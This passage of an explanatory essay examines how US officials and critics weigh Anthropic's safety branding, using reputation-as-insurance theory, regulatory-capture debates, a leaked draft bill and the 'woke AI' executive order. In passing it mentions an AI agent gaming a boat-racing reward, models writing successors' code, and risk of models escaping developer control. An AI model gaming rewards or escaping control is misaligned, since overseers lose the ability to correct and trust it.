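# How US and European officials judge AI developers' safety claims, and what those claims are worth as reputational insurance

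## Safety branding and the idea of reputation as insurance

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and most of them tell the public that they do so carefully. Safety branding is a developer's claim to be more careful than its rivals, backed by published policies, warnings and limits on use. The claim reaches several audiences that can reward or punish the developer: regulators, government buyers, customers, voters and investors. These audiences disagree about it. Since 2025 US federal officials have attacked the developer that makes the claim most loudly, while the European Union and several US states have written similar commitments into law. Business scholars have an older theory that a good reputation works like an insurance policy, which costs money in ordinary times and pays out when something goes wrong.

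### The developers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, markets itself on safety more than any other large developer. Former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded it in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing US regulators require before a company first sells shares to the public, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of its board. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes calls safety central to Anthropic's brand and therefore expects it to say more than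 almost any other AI company about models that go wrong.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit whose mission was to ensure that very advanced AI benefits everyone. It still states that mission and publishes a good deal about how it tests its models, but most people know it for its products, and safety is one of several claims it makes.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, builds the Gemini models. Its founders were talking about the dangers of advanced AI well before most of the industry, but Google sells Gemini mainly on what it can do and how it is built into the company's other products.

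Meta became known in AI for Llama, a family of models that anyone could download and modify. It marketed itself on openness, and Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist for years, publicly dismissed the idea that AI might wipe out humanity.

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, is the odd case. Elon Musk, who founded it in 2023 and has since folded it into his rocket company SpaceX, has warned about AI for more than a decade. Yet he has marketed Grok as a chatbot with fewer restraints than its competitors.

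All five have published a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them, so a framework alone no longer sets a company apart. Anthropic stands out for how much it has added to its framework.

### What the claim consists of

Anthropic first issued its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, covers industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, regular reports on the risks of the company's models, and outside review of those reports. When developers release a new model, they also publish a model report that describes how they tested the model and what they found.

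Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and it gave about 94 of roughly 300 pages to risks of all kinds. Nolan thought these were perhaps the wildest disclosures any company had made when going public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained instead that Anthropic mentioned extinction only briefly and played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, all in order to sound like a normal company.

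The fourth element is usage limits. Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which put it in open conflict with the federal government. The last element is support for legislation. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks.

These elements differ greatly in what they cost a developer. Any company can write a framework, and a warning costs little unless it frightens off customers, but turning down a government's terms can lose a company contracts. An audience will learn more about whether a developer means what it says from the costlier elements.

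### The claim and the practice behind it

A developer's conduct may match, exceed or fall short of the claims in its safety branding. The history of one promise shows how hard it can be to tell branding from conduct.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions of Anthropic's policy defined levels of capability and the safety and security measures each level would require. The company also committed to pausing if its safety work fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) dropped this promise from version 3.0 of what it called a voluntary framework. Firstpost reported that the company attributed the change to heightened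 competition and the lack of effective regulation across the industry.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the policy's lead drafter addressed whether the revision broke a promise. The drafter noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had said in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But readers could easily get the impression that the company had committed to stopping even if others did not, and the drafter accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. This account of the text is fair but rather damaging. Few people read the escape clauses, so Anthropic's reputation grew out of the mistaken impression, and the revision put that reputation at risk.

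Critics draw harsher conclusions. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, says Anthropic had marketed itself with a "veneer of safety". She thinks even the first version of the policy focused on distant catastrophes at the expense of harms from present-day chatbots. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the center, a research and advocacy non-profit, had signed a joint statement shortly before the company's share sale. The signatories contrasted Anthropic's warnings about self-improving AI with its race to build such AI first.

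A third reading, from Thompson's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026), is that Anthropic sincerely believes in its commitment to safety, and that this belief gives it licence to favour its business aggressively and even to challenge the US government. If he is right, other audiences should worry about the same sincerity that safety advocates hope to find.

### Godfrey's argument

Paul Godfrey, a professor of strategy at Brigham Young University, set out the insurance theory in *The Relationship between Corporate Philanthropy and Shareholder Wealth* (2005). Economists had long asked why a company that exists to make money should give any of it away. Godfrey argued that good deeds earn a company credit it can draw on later. His argument is theoretical, and the paper does not test it.

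The argument begins with what a company stands to lose. Much of a firm's value lies in its relationships: the loyalty of employees, the trust of suppliers, the attachment of customers to a brand, the sense among regulators that the firm is legitimate. Godfrey calls this relational wealth. No insurer will cover it, because the losses are hard to measure, differ from firm to firm, and often follow from decisions the firm took on purpose. (AI developers may have trouble buying ordinary cover too. Anthropic warned investors, Nolan reports, that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.)

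A firm can build up moral capital instead, which is the goodwill it earns from an audience that approves of its conduct. Godfrey attaches two conditions, and everything later depends on them. The audience must think the conduct good by its own values, and it must think the motive genuine. If it suspects the firm of currying favour, the good deed counts against the firm. One bad mark is enough to spoil the result:

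| | Audience believes the firm is sincere | Audience believes the firm is currying favour |
|---|---|---|
| **Audience approves of the conduct** | Positive moral capital | Negative moral capital |
| **Audience objects to the conduct** | Negative moral capital | Strongly negative moral capital |

Godfrey supposes that when something then goes wrong, people reason roughly as criminal courts do. Under the common law, guilt requires both a harmful act and a guilty mind, which the prosecution can show through intention, knowledge of the harm, negligence or recklessness. People cannot observe a company's state of mind, so they have to infer it from other evidence. Godfrey points to the US guidelines for sentencing corporations, under which a court asks whether the firm had a serious compliance programme, disclosed the offence itself and tried to repair the damage, and how it had behaved before.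 A published safety framework and a prompt incident report look much like attempts to answer those questions in advance.

Moral capital serves as character evidence. An audience that already thinks well of a firm is more likely to attribute harm to an accident than to recklessness, and so punishes the firm less. The punishment might be a fine, a lawsuit, a boycott, a new regulation or closer scrutiny. The firm's relationships also suffer less damage in the first place. In BYU News' *Corporate philanthropy adds to shareholder wealth, says BYU study*, Godfrey predicts smaller fines, shorter boycotts and a quicker recovery in the share price. The insurance value of a firm's reputation is the part of the loss it avoids in this way.

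How much should a firm pay for it? Suppose it has safe assets worth *A* and relational wealth worth *L*, with a probability α of losing *L*. Its expected wealth without cover is

α*A* + (1 − α)(*A* + *L*) = *A* + *L* − α*L*.

If the firm spends *p* on good works that protect *L* completely, its wealth is *A* + *L* − *p*. This equals its expected wealth without protection when *p* = α*L*, so that is the most it should spend. With $10 billion of relational wealth and a 5% chance of losing it, the limit is $500 million. This calculation is perhaps too simple. It assumes that moral capital protects all of *L*, which Godfrey elsewhere does not quite claim, and that being protected does not change α. Brammer and Pavelin (2005), in *Corporate reputation and an insurance motivation for corporate social investment*, question the second assumption. They argue that a firm that expects forgiveness may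 behave worse, so the effect of such insurance on society is ambiguous.

The theory applies to some AI safety measures better than others. Godfrey extends it from charity to other conduct that serves a social good, provided the law does not require that conduct and it goes beyond what the firm seeks from its transactions. Refusing a lucrative government use fits that description well, but a security feature that corporate customers pay for does not. Once a legislature requires safety frameworks, publishing one is compliance, which in Godfrey's view can earn a firm a reputation for responsibility but not for exemplary character.

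In another respect, AI is close to his ideal case. He expects moral capital to count most when other evidence about a firm is unclear, for example because legal standards are undeveloped or ethical norms are disputed. He expects it to count least when the firm's other conduct plainly contradicts it, and notes that no amount of charity could have spared Enron.

### When the claim raises the blame

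The Enron example suggests how reputational insurance can fail. A firm with a good record that then misbehaves may be punished more harshly than a firm that never claimed anything. The extra punishment for contradicting its own claims is called the hypocrisy penalty.

Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) first tested the idea experimentally in *Corporate hypocrisy*. They defined corporate hypocrisy as the belief that a firm claims to be something it is not, and showed consumers a company's statement about its social responsibility together with reports of conduct that contradicted it. People saw more hypocrisy when the company made the statement before the bad conduct than when it made the statement only after the conduct had come to light. Perceived hypocrisy weakened people's belief that the firm was socially responsible, which in turn lowered their opinion of it.

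The order matters because a claim made before a harmful act gives the audience a standard to hold the firm to, so the act also breaks the firm's word. It also gives the audience reason to decide that the firm's earlier good conduct was for show, which moves the firm from the left-hand column of Godfrey's table to the right. Safety branding comes before the incident almost by definition, which is the order Wagner and colleagues found worse.

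An AI developer has two further difficulties. The first is that people perceive hypocrisy more strongly when a company's good record and its misdeed lie in the same domain, as Chen, Hang and colleagues (2020) found in *Corporate Social (Ir)responsibility and Corporate Hypocrisy*. A developer that claims to be careful with its models and then loses control of one would therefore seem more hypocritical than an oil company that funds a children's hospital and then spills oil. The second difficulty comes from the developer's own warnings. Knowledge of the harm is one of the marks of a guilty mind, and a company whose chief executive has estimated the probability of human extinction can hardly claim afterwards that nobody saw the danger.

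A developer that breaks its safety promises has a partial defence against the charge of hypocrisy if people believe it meant to keep them. Chen and colleagues stress that people's judgments depend on whether they infer a genuine motive, since a firm may also fall short because it lacks the ability or resources. An audience that believes the developer was sincere has grounds to call it inept rather than hypocritical, but a regulator may not find ineptitude any more reassuring in a company that builds powerful AI.

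### An audience that objects

Both the protection and the penalty depend on an audience that wants the firm to behave as it says it does. Godfrey knew that some audiences would not. AT&T, the telephone company, had long given money to Planned Parenthood, which provides contraception and abortions, but stopped after anti-abortion groups put pressure on it in 1990. Supporters of abortion rights concluded that the company had never been sincere, while opponents of abortion saw no reason to thank a firm that had acted only under pressure. AT&T ended up with less goodwill on both sides than if it had never given.

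A firm can also lose approval without changing what it does. For years, companies that sponsored the Boy Scouts of America were supporting an organization nearly everyone liked. After the Supreme Court upheld the Scouts' right to exclude gay members and leaders in 2000, the same donations meant taking a side in a public dispute, and several large sponsors left. Godfrey generally advises companies with many different audiences to back causes that almost everybody supports, such as clean water or basic health care.

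Anthropic no longer assumes that care in building AI is a cause of that sort, though it might once have seemed one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company has told investors its stance may bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". A hostile audience would then be doing ongoing harm to a developer over its safety branding, even when no incident has happened, and Godfrey's calculation does not include that harm. What is the insurance worth when one powerful audience approves of the claim and another objects to it?

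## The charge of fear-mongering and regulatory capture

US officials distrusted AI companies that ask for safety rules well before any official singled out Anthropic. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance addressed an international AI summit in Paris. Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit*, described his speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb the technology's risks. According to the transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, which had been the title of an earlier summit. The Post Millennial's *JD Vance lays out plan for American AI dominance at Paris summit* quotes him as saying that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyse a promising technology. He also advised other governments that when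 a very large company asks for safety regulation, they should find out whether it would benefit the public or only the company.

Eight months later a White House colleague of his applied this advice to Anthropic.

### The quarrel of October 2025

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, prompted the charge with a talk at a conference in Berkeley, which he published in his newsletter on 13 October. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalled seeing shapes in his dark bedroom as a child, then turning on the light and finding a pile of clothes on a chair. He compared AI systems to those shapes, but said that when people turn on the light now, they find that the creatures are real. He reported that Anthropic's latest model had shown more signs of awareness of its own situation, and that AI systems were beginning to write parts of the code for their successors. He was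 optimistic about how far the technology would go and "deeply afraid" of it. He complained that some people were spending heavily to persuade the public that AI was only a tool.

Clark asked for mild policies. He wanted the industry to listen more to labour groups and religious leaders, and he invited the public to force companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misbehaving systems. A suspicious reader might have focused instead on his remark that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things".

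David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that a regulated firm shapes rules to serve its own interest, often by burdening smaller rivals. He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. The most recent state law of this kind was SB 53, a California transparency law that Anthropic had endorsed and the governor had signed about two weeks earlier.

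Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed the California law only because Congress had not passed a national one. He compared transparency about AI to the labels on food and medicine. He also hoped that modest rules now would spare the industry the kind of restrictive reaction that nuclear power faced. That last argument could be right even if a company made it for commercial reasons alone.

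*Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) describes how other people soon joined the dispute. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in California to make law for the whole country. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and said the same of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Sacks replied that Hoffman was the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against the president, and Elon Musk endorsed Sacks in one word. Sacks denied Bloomberg's suggestion that his criticism had prompted federal scrutiny of Anthropic. He said that the White House had just approved Claude for government use and that Anthropic had chosen to present itself as the administration's foe.

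Most of these people had a stake in the dispute. Hoffman's firm had invested in Anthropic, Musk ran a competitor, and Sacks came from a business that makes its money on start-ups. Dismissing Anthropic's warnings because of its financial stake would mean dismissing most of the replies for the same reason.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on 21 October with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), which listed what the company had done for the administration, including a $200 million defence agreement and an offer of Claude to federal agencies for a dollar. He said Anthropic had opposed only one provision of Trump's big legislative package that year, a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. He answered the charge of capture mainly by pointing out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue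 below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that Anthropic sold to tens of thousands of start-ups and had no reason to damage them. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) highlighted his more conciliatory line that managing AI's effects on society should be "a matter of policy over politics".

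In December, Amodei travelled to Washington to meet administration officials and a bipartisan group of senators. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, presented the visit as an effort to mend strained relations with the White House. Nothing had gone wrong with Anthropic's models to make this necessary. The visit is a small example of the ongoing work that safety branding creates for a developer when its audience is hostile, even if no incident has happened.

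### How a safety rule can favour the firm that asks for it

Sacks's accusation has a respected precedent in economics. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler of the University of Chicago argued that industries as a rule acquire their own regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He attributed this to the uneven spread of gains and losses. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each of a few firms, which will lobby hard for it, while each customer loses a few dollars and has little reason to follow the matter. One of his examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways stood to gain from low limits, and farmers who owned trucks from high ones.

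Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 how such rules win public support, using the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they think Sunday drinking is wrong. Bootleggers support them too, because the laws close their legal competitors for a day. A politician who votes for the law can talk about the Baptists without ever mentioning the bootleggers, and this works because the Baptists are sincere.

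In the AI version of the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory, safety researchers would be the Baptists and the large developers the bootleggers. Anthropic is unusual because it may be both. Its founders can sincerely believe their warnings while its shareholders profit from the resulting law.

The profit would come mostly through fixed costs. If complying with a rule costs $5 million a year in lawyers, auditors and reports, whatever the size of the company, a firm with $50 million in revenue spends a tenth of it on compliance. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, so the same $5 million would be less than a hundredth of one per cent of it. The larger firm might therefore be glad of the rule, even though it costs both firms money. Ojha makes this point in *Dario’s Treebeard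 Problem*: the big laboratories can hire lawyers, auditors and former regulators, while "Smaller labs get the bill." Delay works in a similar way, because a company that has to wait months for permission to release a model is much better off if it has other products to sell in the meantime.

Warnings from an AI developer deserve extra suspicion because the developer holds most of the evidence, and outsiders cannot easily check what an unreleased model can do. A developer that says its product may be dangerously powerful is also telling investors that the product is powerful, which they hope to hear. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted complaints that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance and was using frightening scenarios as marketing. These motives would not make a particular warning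 false, since a company can profit from fear of a real danger.

### The charge in 2026

SB 53 was a modest law, mostly about disclosure. In 2026 Anthropic began to ask for much more, which gave its critics more to criticize. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. The company's accompanying proposal, of the same title, called for independent evaluation of the most capable models and for government authority to block dangerous ones, "beyond what exists in current law or in existing proposals in Congress".

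The next month, a dispute began over open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway*, reported that Google and OpenAI signed and that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to decline. Bokhari (2026), in *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep*, suspected that the talk of cyberattacks and bioweapons had a selfish motive. Amodei had said he did not want to ban open-weight models as a category, but Bokhari argued that the measures Amodei did want, such as mandatory safety tests and a crackdown on training new models from the outputs of existing ones, could still severely restrict open models.

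The charge is stronger over open models than it was over SB 53, because free models compete with the ones Anthropic sells. A developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a regulator worried about misuse would have to be stricter with open models before release. A company could favour such rules purely for safety reasons and still gain commercially from them.

Sacks, by then out of government, restated his case in August. According to Kahn, this began on the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, when the investor Gavin Baker said he had heard from people he trusted that Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks thought the reported belief hubristic, and repeated his claim that the company was using fear to obtain strict rules that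 only it could easily satisfy, at the expense of start-ups and open models. He later warned on X against "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China adopted no such constraints.

Amodei replied that Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that slow down the frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. He said that whether regulation leads to capture depends on what is in it, and that both Silicon Valley libertarians and their opponents oversimplify.

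In the same exchange, Sacks made a better argument than his original charge. He wrote that Amodei believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, whereas Sacks and his allies believe it is "too powerful to centralize". This is a serious disagreement about where the danger lies, and Sacks takes for granted that Amodei believes what he says.

Critics outside the right are also suspicious of Anthropic's proposals. In September Amodei argued in another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for slowing AI development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with him that commercial incentives were driving a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a $30 trillion market. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thought Trump was a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but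 did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules. From the conservative side, Doescher (2026) argued in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that Anthropic could not afford to see the industry's "effective oligopoly" end unless the company's revenue kept accelerating.

### Two accusations in one phrase

The charge of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" combines a claim about motive, that Anthropic does not believe its warnings or inflates them, with a claim about effect, that the rules it wants would favour large, established companies. Either can be true without the other. A company that believes its warnings may back a law that happens to ruin its smaller competitors, as Yandle's Baptists helped the bootleggers. It is also possible for a company to exaggerate a danger to impress investors while supporting a law that does its rivals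 no harm.

The two accusations also damage a firm's moral capital differently. Someone who accepts only the second can object to what Anthropic does and still think it honest, but someone who accepts both will see a bad act done for a bad reason, which is the worst case in Godfrey's scheme.

The evidence on sincerity is indirect. Clark recalls that he and Amodei published a post in December 2016, when both worked at OpenAI, about an AI system that had learned to play a boat-racing game. The boat circled in the middle of the course without ever finishing the race, hitting the same targets for points and repeatedly setting itself on fire. Amodei loved the boat because, he said, it explained the safety problem. The post appeared more than four years before Anthropic existed, so he can hardly have invented the worry to protect the company. The anecdote doesn't prove that every later warning has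 been fair, since people can exaggerate sincere beliefs when it benefits them.

The claim about effect is easier to test. If Anthropic is pursuing capture of the kind Sacks describes, the laws it supports should burden small firms, other large developers should welcome those laws, and Anthropic should give up little that it values.

### Start-ups, rivals and forgone revenue

The text of the laws contradicts Sacks on start-ups. SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and other states have also set size thresholds. Anthropic's June proposal would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation, and only if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. A company at the revenue threshold would spend 1% of its revenue on the hypothetical $5 million rule, while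 the firm with $50 million in revenue would be exempt and spend nothing.

The exemptions offer less protection to companies that might displace Anthropic. Lawfare noted that Amodei has repeatedly insisted on sparing smaller companies that do not operate at the frontier, but a serious challenger has to operate there. A new laboratory with rich backers and no revenue would fall under Anthropic's proposal once it spent a billion dollars on research. Five million dollars would matter little to such a company, but a long delay before release might harm it. Legislators might also lower the thresholds once the regulatory system exists. This gives some support to Sacks's complaint about a "patchwork" of state laws, because each state can set its own threshold and change it later. However, this is a prediction about future legislators, and Sacks had accused Anthropic of already damaging start-ups.

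Kahn offers a different rebuttal. He borrows a quip from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that the law requires more of someone selling sandwiches in San Francisco than of the leading AI developers, which is still true of federal law. Yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants. Kahn admits that food safety rules are probably easier for the big chains to follow, but thinks the public is better off with the rules. Opening a restaurant takes a tiny fraction of the money needed to train a frontier model, which weakens the comparison. But this does not help Sacks much, because the price of computing power already keeps nearly everyone from building frontier models, and an audit adds little to that cost.

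Rivals' behaviour also fits Sacks's account poorly, at least in 2025. Anthropic was the only major laboratory to back SB 53, as Nolan reports, and OpenAI said only after the bill passed that it could "live with it". If the law had entrenched the established companies, one would expect more of them to have wanted it. The law could still have favoured Anthropic in a subtler way. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so requiring others to do the same would raise their costs and leave its own almost unchanged. This advantage cannot have been large, because its main competitors had frameworks too.

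In September 2026, according to Karpf, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal to slow down, though their responses did not commit them to anything. A slowdown that bound all the leading companies would tend to keep them in the lead, which is closer to the pattern Stigler described. It is less clear why companies behind Anthropic would want to preserve the current ranking.

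Amodei says that Anthropic gave up "significant short-term revenue" by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control, and that no other frontier developer had done the same. He gives no figure. The policy also benefits Anthropic by keeping its models away from some of the firms most likely to copy them. The company's support for state laws lost it goodwill in the White House, and its refusal to allow certain military uses led to a much more damaging dispute.

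None of this has visibly slowed Anthropic's growth. Amodei put its annual revenue rate at $7 billion in October 2025, and ten months later it was around nine times as high. Constantin suggests that the company's isolation and its success are connected. The sacrifices may still have been real, but they can reassure sceptics only if sceptics can see what the company gave up, and outsiders mostly have to take its word for that.

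### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. It was the best evidence yet of what the company wanted from a law it could word itself. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Independent evaluators would examine developers, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

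Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case there to block a model. No other agency or official could suspend one. The bill would also have let federal law override state law (preemption) in areas such as public disclosure and incident reporting.

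Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House in July. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) sets out the differences. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would need no licence and would have no common standard to meet. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

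Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, including the California law that only Anthropic among the major laboratories had supported. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that a court order against a dangerous model would probably be harder to obtain under the draft than under existing law. In June, Anthropic had asked for more government authority than existing law provides. Hashim, however, considered the draft's provisions on security, models that escape containment and the automation of AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

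This is good evidence for the view that Anthropic's public positions serve its interests. The company had publicly called for a power to block models, then quietly drafted a law that made the power hard to use. A weak federal law that displaces stronger state laws is a clear case of regulatory capture in Stigler's broad sense, in which an industry acquires the regulation it prefers.

Anthropic's draft is poor evidence for what Sacks actually said, however. A company that wanted to burden its smaller rivals with compliance costs would ask for demanding licences, expensive audits and a powerful agency with discretion over releases. The draft had undemanding evaluators and an agency that could neither set safety standards nor stop a model without going to court, which is far from a DMV for AI. Its protections would extend to OpenAI, Google and any challenger large enough to fall under the law.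 It would also have replaced part of the state patchwork that Sacks complained about.

Hashim argues more convincingly that Anthropic was trying to protect itself after becoming a target of the executive branch. In June, the administration had temporarily restricted foreign access to one of Anthropic's leading models, which gave the company good reason to want a judge between itself and the Commerce Department. Its fear may be justified, but the resulting bill may still be bad at stopping dangerous models.

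Anthropic defended the bill in two ways that are not very consistent. A spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the proposals in the June framework, and that these were sensible policies on which Congress should act. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a more tentative statement that Anthony Cimino, the head of federal affairs, made after several days of criticism. Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to see what the framework would look like as a bill, so Anthropic had shared a draft with a few congressional offices. He said the draft did not include everything the company would like to see in law, partly because some of Amodei's newer ideas were not ready. He conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz argued that a company that circulates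 a bill is saying what it wants, and that Anthropic had shown it would be roughly content with something he considered unacceptable.

Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, observed that Anthropic, long seen as the lab that promoted safety, was now on the defensive. It had angered its natural allies, and there is little sign that it won over any opponents. On 30 November Amodei published five principles for AI legislation and warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, noted that Democrats, who are friendlier to such laws, would take control of both houses of Congress in January. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote in the conservative *National Review* that the proposals had met with a "chilly reception"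 outside Anthropic. Two days later, another conservative outlet, The Patriot Post, asked in *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) who stood to benefit most from the rules.

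## The "woke AI" order and the charge that safety is ideology

During the quarrel of October 2025, David Sacks also accused Anthropic of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. "Woke" is American conservatives' scornful word for left-wing views on race, sex and gender. SB 53, the California transparency law in dispute, sets no rules for how chatbots discuss those subjects. The presidential order against "woke AI" in government, which Sacks had helped design three months earlier, does not deal with catastrophic risk. Officials and their allies took several more steps to turn a complaint about chatbots' politics into one about safety.

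### The text of the order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It begins with the damage that "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) allegedly does to AI. DEI usually means programmes that try to include disadvantaged groups. Trump's definition for AI includes distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how races and sexes appear in a model's output, discriminating, and incorporating concepts such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. He calls DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI", though safety researchers normally use "existential threat" for threats to humanity.

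He gives three examples. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures users asked for. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, though it did so for other races. A third answered that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order doesn't name the models, but the first description fits Google's Gemini, whose pictures of this kind caused an uproar in early 2024. The third example faults a model for taking nuclear war too lightly, a criticism that does not apply well to people who worry about catastrophes.

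Under the order, agencies may buy only large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) whose developers followed two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer truthfully when users want facts or analysis, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the output unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

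That last exception is wide, because Trump told the budget office to let sellers satisfy the neutrality principle by being open about their ideological judgments, for instance by disclosing test results or the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). A developer that declared its values could apparently comply, although it is hard to see how its model would also be a neutral tool.

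The order binds executive and military departments, independent agencies and government-owned corporations. It imposes no duty on companies that do not sell to them, and Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market. New contracts must require sellers to comply with the order's principles. If a seller breaks the terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable period, the agency can end the contract and charge the seller for removing the model. Agencies should revise existing contracts where they can. The budget office may make exceptions for national security systems.

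The order does not contain the word "safety" and has no provisions on biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over AI systems. A model could satisfy both principles and still help someone make a pathogen, since accurate instructions for doing so would have no political slant.

### What a seller has to supply

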